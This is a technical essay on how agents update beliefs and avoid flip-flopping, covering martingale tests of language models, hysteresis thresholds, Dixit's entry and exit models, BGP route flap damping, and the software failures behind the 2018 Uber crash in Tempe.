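A detector might judge each camera frame separately, with readings that are right 80% of the time. It reports an 80% or 20% chance of a bicycle, depending on the latest reading. These reports are calibrated if bicycles and vehicles are equally common. But if the readings are independent, the report switches between the two values on 32% of frames, however long the detector runs. Over ten readings, its expected movement is 1.13, compared with at most 0.25 for an agent that remembers earlier readings. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar case to show that a calibration check can miss this fault. The detector's hundredth report is no more accurate than its first, whereas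 an agent that combines the same readings becomes far more accurate as they accumulate.

Partial forgetting can also make an agent's beliefs move much more than they should. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, an agent receives 20 readings that are each right 75% of the time and then learns the truth. If it raises its previous odds to the power 0.95 before each update, which discards a little of what it knew, its beliefs move 14% too much. With a power of 0.75, which discards more, they move 144% too much.

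Frames that share their errors cause a less obvious problem. In the earlier example, where half of all frames repeat the one before, an agent that assumes independence is at 80% after one frame. The next frame agrees with the first 84% of the time, so the agent's next probability averages 87%. This predictable rise breaks the martingale rule. But the agent seems to move too little in that step, because its movement is only 0.03 while its uncertainty falls by 0.07. The total movement (0.27) exceeds the 0.25 that it should average only when the log includes the truth, and with it the occasional drop from 94% to zero. A test that leaves out the final outcome can therefore lead to the wrong fix.

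A sound belief can also reverse often when the fact it concerns keeps changing. The limits apply only to a fixed fact, and "the cyclist is moving now" can change from true to false and back. If the cyclist has a 1% chance of starting or stopping at each step, an agent that is 99% sure the cyclist is stationary should predictably drop to about 98% before the next reading. The limits do apply to a statement with a fixed time, such as "the cyclist will be in the lane at 12:00:05", even though the cyclist's movements change. They don't apply to "the cyclist will be in the lane within three seconds", because the three seconds restart with every frame.

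The number of label flips also doesn't show how far the probability has moved. A hundred flips between 49% and 51% add up to a movement of 0.04, while ten flips between 30% and 70% add up to 1.6. A sequence of labels, like the one from the Tempe crash, is therefore not enough to apply either check. If a fleet tracks a million objects a day, as many as 1,370 of them could show six swings of 0.5 without any fault in its software. Engineers should therefore look at how often such swings happen across many objects.

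### Language models that move too little or too much

Researchers have run these tests on large language models, with results that at first seem to conflict. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's present belief predicts its next change of belief. They gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. They then fitted a line:

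change in belief = M × present belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M is zero. A positive M means that higher beliefs tend to rise more than lower ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.04 on the forecasting questions and 0.10 on the contested opinions. At 0.10, a belief that starts 30 points higher gains 3 points more at each step. On the forecasting questions, answers also tended to be less accurate when changes of belief were predictable.

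In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues found the opposite when new data kept arriving. They tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions, peptides, solar-cell molecules and catalysts. In each of ten rounds, a model chose three to ten experiments and received the results from a lookup table. Some prompts gave the full chemical names, some replaced most of them with generic labels, and some disguised the task as a choice among things such as cars, animals and trees.

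A separate model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each model believed that a given ingredient belonged to the best combination. Whether the ingredient belongs is a fixed fact, so the martingale rule applies. Akke and colleagues left one catalyst dataset out of this analysis because the models' beliefs were too hard to determine there.

Such estimates contain errors, which can look like overreaction. If the estimate of a belief is too high in one round, the belief will probably seem to fall in the next. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points add about 0.02 to the apparent movement at every change, or 0.18 over nine changes, even if the true belief stays still. Augenblick and Rabin had noted this effect, and Akke and colleagues worked out a correction. Each error enters two successive changes with opposite signs, so the size of the errors can be estimated from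 how much successive changes cancel. For the slope M, they used the belief from one round earlier, because the error in that estimate does not affect the next change.

The correction was tested on a simulated agent that updated perfectly but whose beliefs were observed with noise. The agent appeared to overreact on both measures before the correction was applied, but afterward both were indistinguishable from zero.

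After the correction, all five models still overreacted on all six remaining datasets with every prompt. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later batches. Inferring their beliefs from the experiments they chose gave the same result. The size of the effect is less certain because the estimated beliefs were also overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell how much of that overconfidence came from the models and how much from the model used to estimate their beliefs.

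Reading errors cannot explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because such errors lower M and the measured M was positive. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. He and colleagues studied models reasoning without gathering new evidence, and they say that responses to outside evidence have yet to be tested. The two studies also used different models, so a direct comparison would require testing the same models in both settings.

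People make both errors too, depending on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) reports experiments in which participants read too much into signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and too little into more reliable ones.

The order of the evidence can also affect an agent's beliefs, although it doesn't change the product of the likelihood ratios. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models judged how likely a defendant was to be convicted. Their estimates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to update as Bayesians.

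A software agent needs a different fix for each of these faults. If it becomes more confident in its beliefs as it reasons, it needs outside evidence, because more reasoning will increase its confidence without making it better informed. If it overreacts to each new result, it should weigh that result against a stored record of earlier ones before changing its plan. Otherwise, it may keep searching long after it has enough evidence to act.

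## Hysteresis: separate thresholds for starting and ending an action

Even a sound belief can hover near the level at which an agent acts, and an agent with a single threshold will then start and stop repeatedly. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20°C and off above 20°C would have the same problem, since a slight draught could make it switch on and off all evening. A typical thermostat turns the heating on at, say, 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C, and leaves it as it is in between. The Schmitt trigger, a circuit that the American scientist Otto Schmitt devised in the 1930s, does the same with a noisy voltage. Its output goes high when the input rises above an upper level and goes low only when the input falls below a lower one.

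With *hysteresis*, the evidence needed to start an action differs from the evidence needed to end it, so what the agent does at a given probability depends on what it was already doing.

Suppose a delivery robot pauses when someone seems likely to cross its path. Over twelve readings, its probability that someone will cross is:

42%, 53%, 47%, 55%, 62%, 48%, 52%, 45%, 57%, 49%, 38%, 44%

With a single threshold of 50%, the robot pauses at the second reading, moves at the third and keeps alternating until the tenth, switching eight times in total. If it pauses above 60% and moves again only below 40%, it switches twice, at the fifth and eleventh readings.

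The pair of thresholds makes the robot pause three readings later. If that delay is unacceptable, a designer can leave the starting threshold at 50% and lower only the ending threshold, for example to 40%. The robot then still switches only twice, and it pauses at the second reading. It stays paused for longer, but that matters little if pausing does little harm.

The gap also has to be wide enough that the usual swings in the probability don't cross both thresholds. In an earlier example, a car's probability of a hazard alternated between 0.5% and 2%. With thresholds of 1% and 0.6%, the car would still repeatedly start and stop braking, because every swing crosses both. Lowering the second threshold to 0.4% would keep it braking steadily.

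### Why a gap can be optimal

The one-shot rule left out the cost of changing course. Let K_start be the cost of starting an action and K_end the cost of ending it. An agent that looks no further than the present decision should then:

start when p > (C_fa + K_start) / (C_fa + C_miss)

end when p < (C_fa − K_end) / (C_fa + C_miss)

With the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, plus 0.5 for each switch between braking and not braking, the car should start braking when the probability rises above 1.5% and release the brakes when it falls below 0.5%.

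An agent that looks further ahead may need a much wider gap, because conditions can reverse soon after it has used resources to switch. Dixit (1989) calculated this gap in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* for a firm that can enter or leave a market. The firm's product sells at a price P that follows a random walk. Production costs w a year, entering costs k, leaving costs l, and the firm discounts future money at a rate ρ. If the price could never change, the firm should enter when P is above w + ρk and leave when P is below w − ρl.

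When the price can change, an idle firm has something valuable that it gives up by entering, namely the option to enter later. An active firm likewise has the option to leave. For a price with no upward or downward trend, the values of the two firms are:

V_idle(P) = B × P^b

V_active(P) = (P − w)/ρ + A × P^(−a)

The term (P − w)/ρ is the value of staying in the market forever, and the terms with A and B are the values of the options. The exponents b and −a are the two values of x that solve ½σ²x(x − 1) = ρ, where σ is the yearly volatility of the price.

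The firm enters at an upper trigger price P_H and leaves at a lower one, P_L. At each trigger, switching must be worth exactly what it costs:

V_active(P_H) − k = V_idle(P_H)

V_active(P_L) = V_idle(P_L) − l

The two value curves must also have the same slope at each trigger. If they met at an angle, the firm could do better by waiting a moment longer and then choosing based on which way the price had moved. These four conditions determine A, B and the two trigger prices.

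*Irreversible Investment, Uncertainty and Hysteresis* (Goodson, 1994) restates Dixit's main numerical case. A firm pays 4 to enter a market and 1 a year to produce, and it can leave for free. The discount rate is 2.5% and the price has a volatility of 10% a year. If the price were fixed, the firm would enter at any price above 1.10 and leave at any price below 1.00. With uncertainty, it should enter at 1.47 and leave at 0.77, so the gap is seven times as wide. Although leaving is free, the firm should accept losses of up to 23% of its production costs before it leaves, because returning would cost another 4.

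Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before investing, and often stay in business at a loss for long periods.

### Why small costs produce wide gaps

Solving the four conditions takes a computer. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) gives approximations that show directly how the gap depends on the switching cost. For entry and exit, the gap grows with the cube root of that cost, and a short derivation shows why.

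Let x be the yearly profit from being active, s the standard deviation of its change over a year, and G(x) the amount by which an active firm is worth more than an idle one. If the gap is narrow, discounting hardly matters inside it, and G obeys:

½s²G″(x) = −x

Let the edges of the gap be at −h and h. The slope of G is zero at both edges, because the two value curves have equal slopes there, so G′(x) = (h² − x²)/s². Between the lower edge and the upper one, G has to rise by the full cost of a round trip, K = k + l. Adding up the slope across the gap gives 4h³/(3s²) = K, and therefore:

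width of the gap = 2h = (6s²K)^(1/3)

For Dixit's main case, with s = 0.1 and K = 4, the formula gives a gap of 0.62 between the thresholds; the exact value is 0.70. If the switching cost falls by a factor of 1,000, the gap between the thresholds narrows only by a factor of ten. Entering and later leaving then costs a total of 0.004, about a day and a half of production costs, but the firm should still wait until the price is 3% above production cost to enter and 3% below it to leave.

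The gain from a switch is proportional to h³ because it depends on the size of the better choice's advantage multiplied by how long the advantage lasts. Inside a narrow gap, the advantage is at most h a year, and it lasts for a time proportional to h², because a random walk takes that long to cover a distance h. Halving the gap cuts the gain to an eighth, so as the gap narrows, even a small switching cost soon outweighs the gain.

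The designer of a car would do better to test different gaps on recorded drives than to simply copy this formula. The formula assumes a price that wanders forever, whereas a sound belief about a fixed fact moves less and less as evidence accumulates. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, which covers many other kinds of price movement, finds that the gap still tends to widen as the switching cost rises, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on how the price moves.

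Dixit's firm has no deadline either. At a car's deadline for braking, the option to wait is worth nothing, so only the switching costs justify a gap between the thresholds. In the example above, the car's thresholds would return to 1.5% and 0.5%.

Goodson adds that the gap narrows if the firm can suspend production instead of leaving for good. Similarly, a car that can slow down needs a wide gap only for the emergency stop.

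### Delays, latches and counts

Designers also use simpler rules, most of which rely on time or on counting:

- A *minimum dwell time* forbids a new switch for a set time after the last one.
- An *on-delay* holds back the action until the condition for starting it has lasted for a set time without a break. An *off-delay* does the same for ending it.
- A *latch* keeps the action going until something outside the rule resets it. Many fire alarms ring until a person turns them off.
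- *M-of-N confirmation* requires at least M of the last N readings to favour the action.

The table applies these rules to the robot's twelve readings, counting any reading above 50% as a reason to pause.

| Rule | Setting | Robot first pauses at reading | Robot finally moves at reading | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 50% | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Two thresholds | 60% and 40% | 5 | 11 | 2 |
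| Minimum dwell time | 4 readings | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| On-delay | 2 readings in a row | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Off-delay | 2 readings in a row | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| M-of-N, for both starting and ending | 3 of the last 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Latch | manual reset | 2 | after a reset | 1 |

All of them remove the chatter, but they put the robot at risk at different times. With the on-delay, the robot pauses for only one reading. With the dwell time, it starts moving at the sixth reading and cannot pause again until the tenth, even if someone steps out at the seventh. For a safety action, a designer should therefore apply a dwell time to ending the action and let the agent start it at any moment.

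A dwell time does have one advantage over a pair of thresholds. With a dwell time of two seconds, the robot can switch at most 30 times a minute, however bad its sensor is. A pair of thresholds gives no such guarantee, because large enough swings will cross both.

Fixed times also ignore how strong the evidence is. An on-delay of half a second holds the robot back for half a second whether the probability is 51% or 99%. (Flight computers that held an old value for 1.2 seconds after a suspect reading appear in a later section.)

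A radar can miss a real aircraft on any one sweep, so radar systems commonly use M-of-N confirmation, which accepts a target once it has produced at least M echoes in N sweeps. Suppose a radar detects a real target on 80% of sweeps, and noise produces a false echo in the same place on 1%. If the rule requires three echoes in five sweeps, the radar confirms a real target 94% of the time and noise in about one of every 100,000 sets of five sweeps. Requiring the three echoes to be consecutive lowers those rates to 72% and about one in 340,000. Implanted defibrillators count fast heartbeats by similar rules.

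### A run of four compared with a lead of four

Requiring consecutive readings to agree is easy to program, but it can be slower and less accurate than the lead-of-four rule described earlier. Suppose an agent calls an object a bicycle or a vehicle as soon as four readings in a row agree, and each reading is independent and right 80% of the time. The agent takes 7.1 readings on average and is wrong in 0.92% of cases. The lead-of-four rule takes an average of 6.6 readings and is wrong in 0.39%.

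The run rule does worse on both measures because it restarts its count whenever the reading changes. Suppose the readings are three for "bicycle", one for "vehicle" and then three more for "bicycle". Under the lead rule, the agent decides at the sixth reading, when "bicycle" is ahead by five to one. Under the run rule, it has a count of only three after the seventh reading, even though six of the seven readings agree. The run rule also leaves the agent undecided after 14 readings more often, in 6.7% of cases compared with about 3% under the lead rule.

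The run rule is also no more accurate than the lead rule when frames share their errors. If half of all frames repeat the one before, as in the earlier example, the run rule is wrong 11.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the lead rule.

### Holding the action and holding the belief

Separate thresholds for starting and ending an action do not change the agent's belief. If a car starts braking at a probability of 1% and the probability then falls to 0.6%, the brakes can stay on while the belief state correctly records 0.6%. A designer can also apply hysteresis to the belief itself. The software might keep the label "bicycle" until another label reaches 60%, or keep reporting an old probability until the new one differs by ten percentage points.

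This makes the log look steadier, but every part of the system that uses the belief works from old information. Suppose the software reports 40% when its evidence supports 49%. The reported value is much more likely to rise to 50% next than to fall to 30%, so the reports break the martingale rule. Acting on the reported 40% also leads to the wrong choice in any decision with a threshold between 40% and 49%.

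Holding the label does little harm if only a dashboard display uses it, but it does more if the car uses the label to predict an object's path, because a wrong label then prolongs the wrong prediction.

Delays in updating the belief also add to delays in starting the action. Suppose the software takes ten readings a second, needs four agreeing readings to change a label, and then applies an on-delay of half a second. The car loses at least 0.9 seconds, during which it travels 18 metres at 20 metres per second. Each delay may look reasonable to the team that chose it, so someone has to add them up and compare the total with the deadline.

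### Route flap damping

Internet engineers have decades of experience with a rule that counts flips and holds back an action in response. The internet consists of many separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange messages about which addresses they can reach. A router announces a route to a block of addresses (a *prefix*) and withdraws the route if the connection fails. A faulty connection can make a route appear and disappear repeatedly, which engineers call *flapping*.

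Every route change makes other routers recalculate their routes. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes how an overloaded router could fail, which added to the load on others and could make them fail too. According to The ISP Column (2007), engineers presented route flap damping as a remedy in October 1993. The 1998 document made it a proposed internet standard.

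Under *route flap damping*, a router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. The score rises with every change and decays exponentially:

penalty after t minutes = present penalty × 2^(−t / half-life)

The router stops using the route when the penalty passes a suppress threshold, and starts again once the penalty has fallen below a lower reuse threshold. By default, Cisco routers add 1,000 to the penalty for a withdrawal and 500 for a change in a route's details, such as its path. Their default suppress threshold is 2,000, the reuse threshold is 750, the penalty halves every 15 minutes, and no suppression lasts longer than an hour.

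Suppose a route disappears three times, two minutes apart. The penalty rises to 1,000, then 1,912, then 2,743, and the router suppresses the route. The penalty takes another 28 minutes to fall to 750.

This is *action suppression*, in which the router deliberately withholds an action (sending traffic along a route) that its ordinary rules would have chosen. The router keeps the suppressed route in its records and continues to track changes to it, so its belief state stays up to date.

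BGP already has a simpler mechanism, a fixed dwell time, with a recommended minimum of 30 seconds between announcements. But Villamizar and colleagues point out that damping a flapping route this way would take a timer of tens of minutes to hours, which would delay stable routes as well. A decaying penalty delays a route only after it has flapped enough. The drawback is that slow flapping escapes damping. If a route disappears once per half-life, its penalty approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it.

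### One withdrawal that looked like four flaps

The scheme treats each change as a separate sign of instability. But *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that a single failure can produce enough changes to suppress a route.

In their example, routers A, B, C, D and E all connect directly to one another, and router X connects only to E. Router A provides the route to some destination. When A loses its connection, it withdraws the route. But E still has stored routes to the destination through B, C and D, and it can't detect that all of them depended on A. So E announces the path E–B–A to X. As corrections arrive from the other routers, E replaces that path with E–B–C–A, then E–C–D–B–A, and finally withdraws the route.

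X has now received three changes of path and a withdrawal. Their penalties total 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500, or slightly less after decay, which is above Cisco's threshold for suppressing a route. If A's connection recovers a few minutes later, X still will not use the route until about 26 minutes after the withdrawal, even though it has no other way to reach the destination.

The penalty counts each of the four messages in full, even though they all have the same cause. X has made the same mistake as an agent that treats ten frames showing the same shadow as ten independent readings.

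Mao and colleagues simulated a single withdrawal followed by a new announcement 500 seconds later. Without damping, every router in a fully connected group had a usable route within 30 seconds. With damping, some routers in a group of ten waited more than 33 minutes, and the wait rose to about an hour in larger groups. Reducing the minimum interval between announcements from 30 seconds to 5 made the problem worse, because E then sent X more of its short-lived paths. The effect depended on how the routers were connected. In another layout, the delays grew as the number of routers rose to seven, but had almost vanished at twelve.

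To find out whether this could happen outside simulations, the researchers searched two one-day records of real BGP messages for paths that grew steadily longer and ended in a withdrawal. They found 8,533 sequences of at least four announcements in one record and 6,828 in the other. These sequences could have led routers to suppress a route, but the records don't show how many routers did.

Mao and colleagues proposed changing what counts as a flap. After a failure, a router usually works through its stored routes from best to worst, so each route it announces is worse than the last. A faulty connection makes the route alternately worse and better. Their method, *selective damping*, adds to the penalty only when the direction of change reverses. In simulations, it removed the false suppressions and needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a route that really was flapping.

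### Raising the threshold

Many network operators turned damping off, and in 2006 RIPE, a forum for operators in Europe and neighbouring regions, advised against using it. RIPE later reversed that advice after new measurements suggested better settings. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), an internet standard based on those measurements, kept the mechanism and recommended a suppress threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators.

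The measurements come from one week in 2010 at a router where 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages. The second column of the table is calculated from the decay formula, for a route that gains 1,000 points each time it flaps.

| Suppress threshold | Steady flapping triggers suppression if faster than once every | Prefixes suppressed | Reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 minutes | 43,342 (13%) | 47% |
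| 6,000 | 3.9 minutes | 4,352 (1.3%) | 19% |
| 12,000 | 1.9 minutes | 720 (0.2%) | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 cut the number of suppressed prefixes by about 90% but lost more than half of the saving in messages. The figures do not separate healthy routes from faulty ones, so they cannot show how many of the 43,342 suppressions were mistakes. As a rough check, the longest sequence in the records that Mao and colleagues searched had eight announcements before the withdrawal. With Cisco's settings, that sequence adds a penalty of at most 8 × 500 + 1,000, or 5,000, which is well above the old threshold but below the new one.

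Pelsser and colleagues also allow routers to have a test mode that calculates penalties without suppressing anything, so an operator can see which routes a setting would affect before turning it on. They mention that an attacker can create false flaps to make other routers suppress a victim's route, and that higher thresholds reduce this weakness only slightly. Any agent that stops acting when its readings flip too often has the same weakness.

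Under the 2014 standard, manufacturers were to keep their default settings to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who turned damping on without changing the threshold therefore still got the old behaviour. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults.

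## Tempe, 2018: a self-driving car that discarded an object's history and delayed braking

A router that wrongly suppresses a route can cut someone off from a website for half an hour. The test car in Tempe had two rules similar to route suppression, but they worked over seconds. One discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, and the other delayed hard braking for a second after the software detected the need for it.

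The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was driving itself north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left. There was no crosswalk there. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

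### The last 5.6 seconds

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predicted its path. The table follows the timeline that the NTSB compiled from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
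| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
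| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car hit at 39 mph, and it had been slowing slightly before the impact only because its route turned right at the next junction. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

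### How the reset hid a steady walk

Each label came with an assumption about where the object was going. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assumed no destination for an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no assumed destination either. The software could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

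When a label changed, the software performed a *reset*, meaning it stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software treated Herzberg as standing still. If the new label lasted for another reading or two, the software built up a short history and predicted that she would move along the left lane, in the same direction as the car. Then the label changed again and the software discarded that history too. The first loss came 5.2 seconds before impact, when lidar detected her as a new object with no known speed, although radar had estimated her speed 0.4 seconds earlier.

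Her actual movement was easy to extrapolate. According to the NTSB, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. The lane widths in its report place the start of that lane about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second. At that pace she would reach the car's lane about 2.4 seconds later and the middle of it after about 3.7 seconds, just as the car arrived. A program that only extended her past positions in a straight line could have predicted the collision nearly four seconds ahead. Real sensor readings are noisier than these round figures, but the prediction did not need to be precise.

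Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk nearly two metres sideways. It had a history for most of that time and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It evidently gave more weight to the assumption that came with the label than to her recorded movement.

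The label "other" was a separate problem. It meant the software did not know what the object was, which is a reason to allow for more kinds of movement, but Uber's software assumed the object would not move. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already partly in the car's lane, the software labelled her "other" again and planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right.

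At 1.2 seconds the label changed back to "bicycle", which again removed her history. This time her position alone was enough to predict that she would be in the car's path, because the software assumed that a bicycle in the car's lane would stay there. The car could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. Nothing in the timeline suggests that it ever detected that she was crossing.

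### When the car had to start braking

The software capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared. It also capped *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration builds up, at 5 metres per second cubed. Limiting jerk makes braking smoother, but at this rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking.

The NTSB did not publish deadlines for stopping within these limits, but simple arithmetic gives them. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph):

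distance while braking builds up = 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.7 metres

speed at the end of the build-up = 20 − 5 × 1.4² / 2 = 15.1 metres per second

distance at full braking = 15.1² / (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres

The total is 42 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds. Without the jerk limit, the deadline is the 1.4 seconds given in the first section.

So the car had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact to stop within its own limits. At that moment the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle in the next lane and detected no conflict. By the time it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the 1.4-second deadline had also passed. The reset and the assumptions about each label had therefore used up the time needed to stop by the time suppression began.

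Police tests at the site found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which was harder braking than its software allowed. From this the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. That deadline looks about a second too early. The NTSB seems to have counted back the 2.1 seconds that the car would take to stop from 44 mph. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed, about 21 metres in this case, so the driver could have waited until about 1.1 seconds before impact.

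All these deadlines are for a complete stop. A car that only slows down arrives later, and a person walking across may have left its path by then.

### The one-second hold

Uber called the second rule action suppression. It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking or more than 5 metres per second cubed of jerk. The system then delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

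The system gave no alert when the hold began. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that it alerted the driver at this point, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this.) If the danger remained after the one-second hold and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

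Under these rules, the car would almost never brake hard for a real obstacle. An emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the limits allowed, and a second without braking increased the amount needed. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object and recognises the emergency as soon as it arises, 42 metres away. After the one-second hold, it has 22 metres left and would have to brake at 9 metres per second squared to stop in time. This exceeds the limit of 7, so the car sounds the alert and slows gently. Recognising the emergency later would mean the car had to brake even harder to stop. The car could brake hard after a hold only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for instance because the obstacle had moved.

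The operator was therefore the only real protection in an emergency, but the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even someone watching the road to respond. A designer who leaves the last decision to a person has to include that person's reaction time in the deadline.

Delaying action makes more sense when there will still be time to act afterwards. In Tempe, it was already too late for the car to stop within the software's limits, so waiting could avoid needless braking if the alarm was false, but could only make a real crash worse.

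The NTSB accepted that a hold like this one, which briefly suppresses a planned manoeuvre, can be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected instead that the car would not brake hard to soften a crash, that Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic brakes, and that only one person was in the car to notice a failure.

### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have achieved

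When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The next table shows results calculated from those two figures, assuming the brakes respond at once. The results are accurate only to within a few miles per hour, because an error of a tenth of a second in the log shifts the car's calculated position by about 2 metres.

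| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None, apart from slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ (Uber's later setting) | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops at about the point of impact |

Removing the hold but keeping the old jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, or about 8 mph if the braking had built on the slight slowing for the turn. Also removing the jerk limit would have cut the energy of the impact to about a fifth of what it was, because energy depends on the square of the speed. A jerk limit is sensible for ordinary driving, but in this emergency it would have done nearly as much harm as the hold.

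Before the final report, an outside researcher named Humphreys reached a similar conclusion. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Humphreys calculates that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph. The impact speed would have been even lower, because a braking car would have taken longer than 1.3 seconds to reach the pedestrian, giving it more time to slow down.

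Braking gently a little earlier would have helped more than braking hard at the end. Suppose the car had started slowing at 2 metres per second squared when the label began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, but had still taken as long to recognise the danger. When it recognised the danger, it would have been travelling at about 15 metres per second with about 27 metres to go, and would have needed about 21 metres to stop within both of the software's limits. This would not have been an emergency by Uber's definition, so the hold would not have applied and the car could have stopped in time.

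This is the option described in the section on optimal stopping, slowing down to gain time. To avoid crawling past every parked van, the car could be designed to slow only for objects that could plausibly reach its lane, but the software would again have to remember how those objects have been moving.

### The brakes that Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system turned both off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In 2018, KQED quoted a different reason Uber had given investigators for not enabling emergency braking under computer control: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

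Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

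The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. However, an independent test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides some support. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The Volvo system had a simpler task than the self-driving system, since it only had to detect that someone was on a collision course and brake, without planning a route through traffic or working out where everyone was heading.

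### Causes and redesign

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also named three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

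That statement omits the reset and the suppression, although the separate findings include criticism of the failure to plan for misclassified pedestrians and the choice not to brake when a crash was unavoidable. Green disputes the choice of probable cause in *Death By Uber 4*, calling it inexplicable to blame the operator first after finding that people inevitably lose vigilance on a route they have completed dozens of times without incident. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

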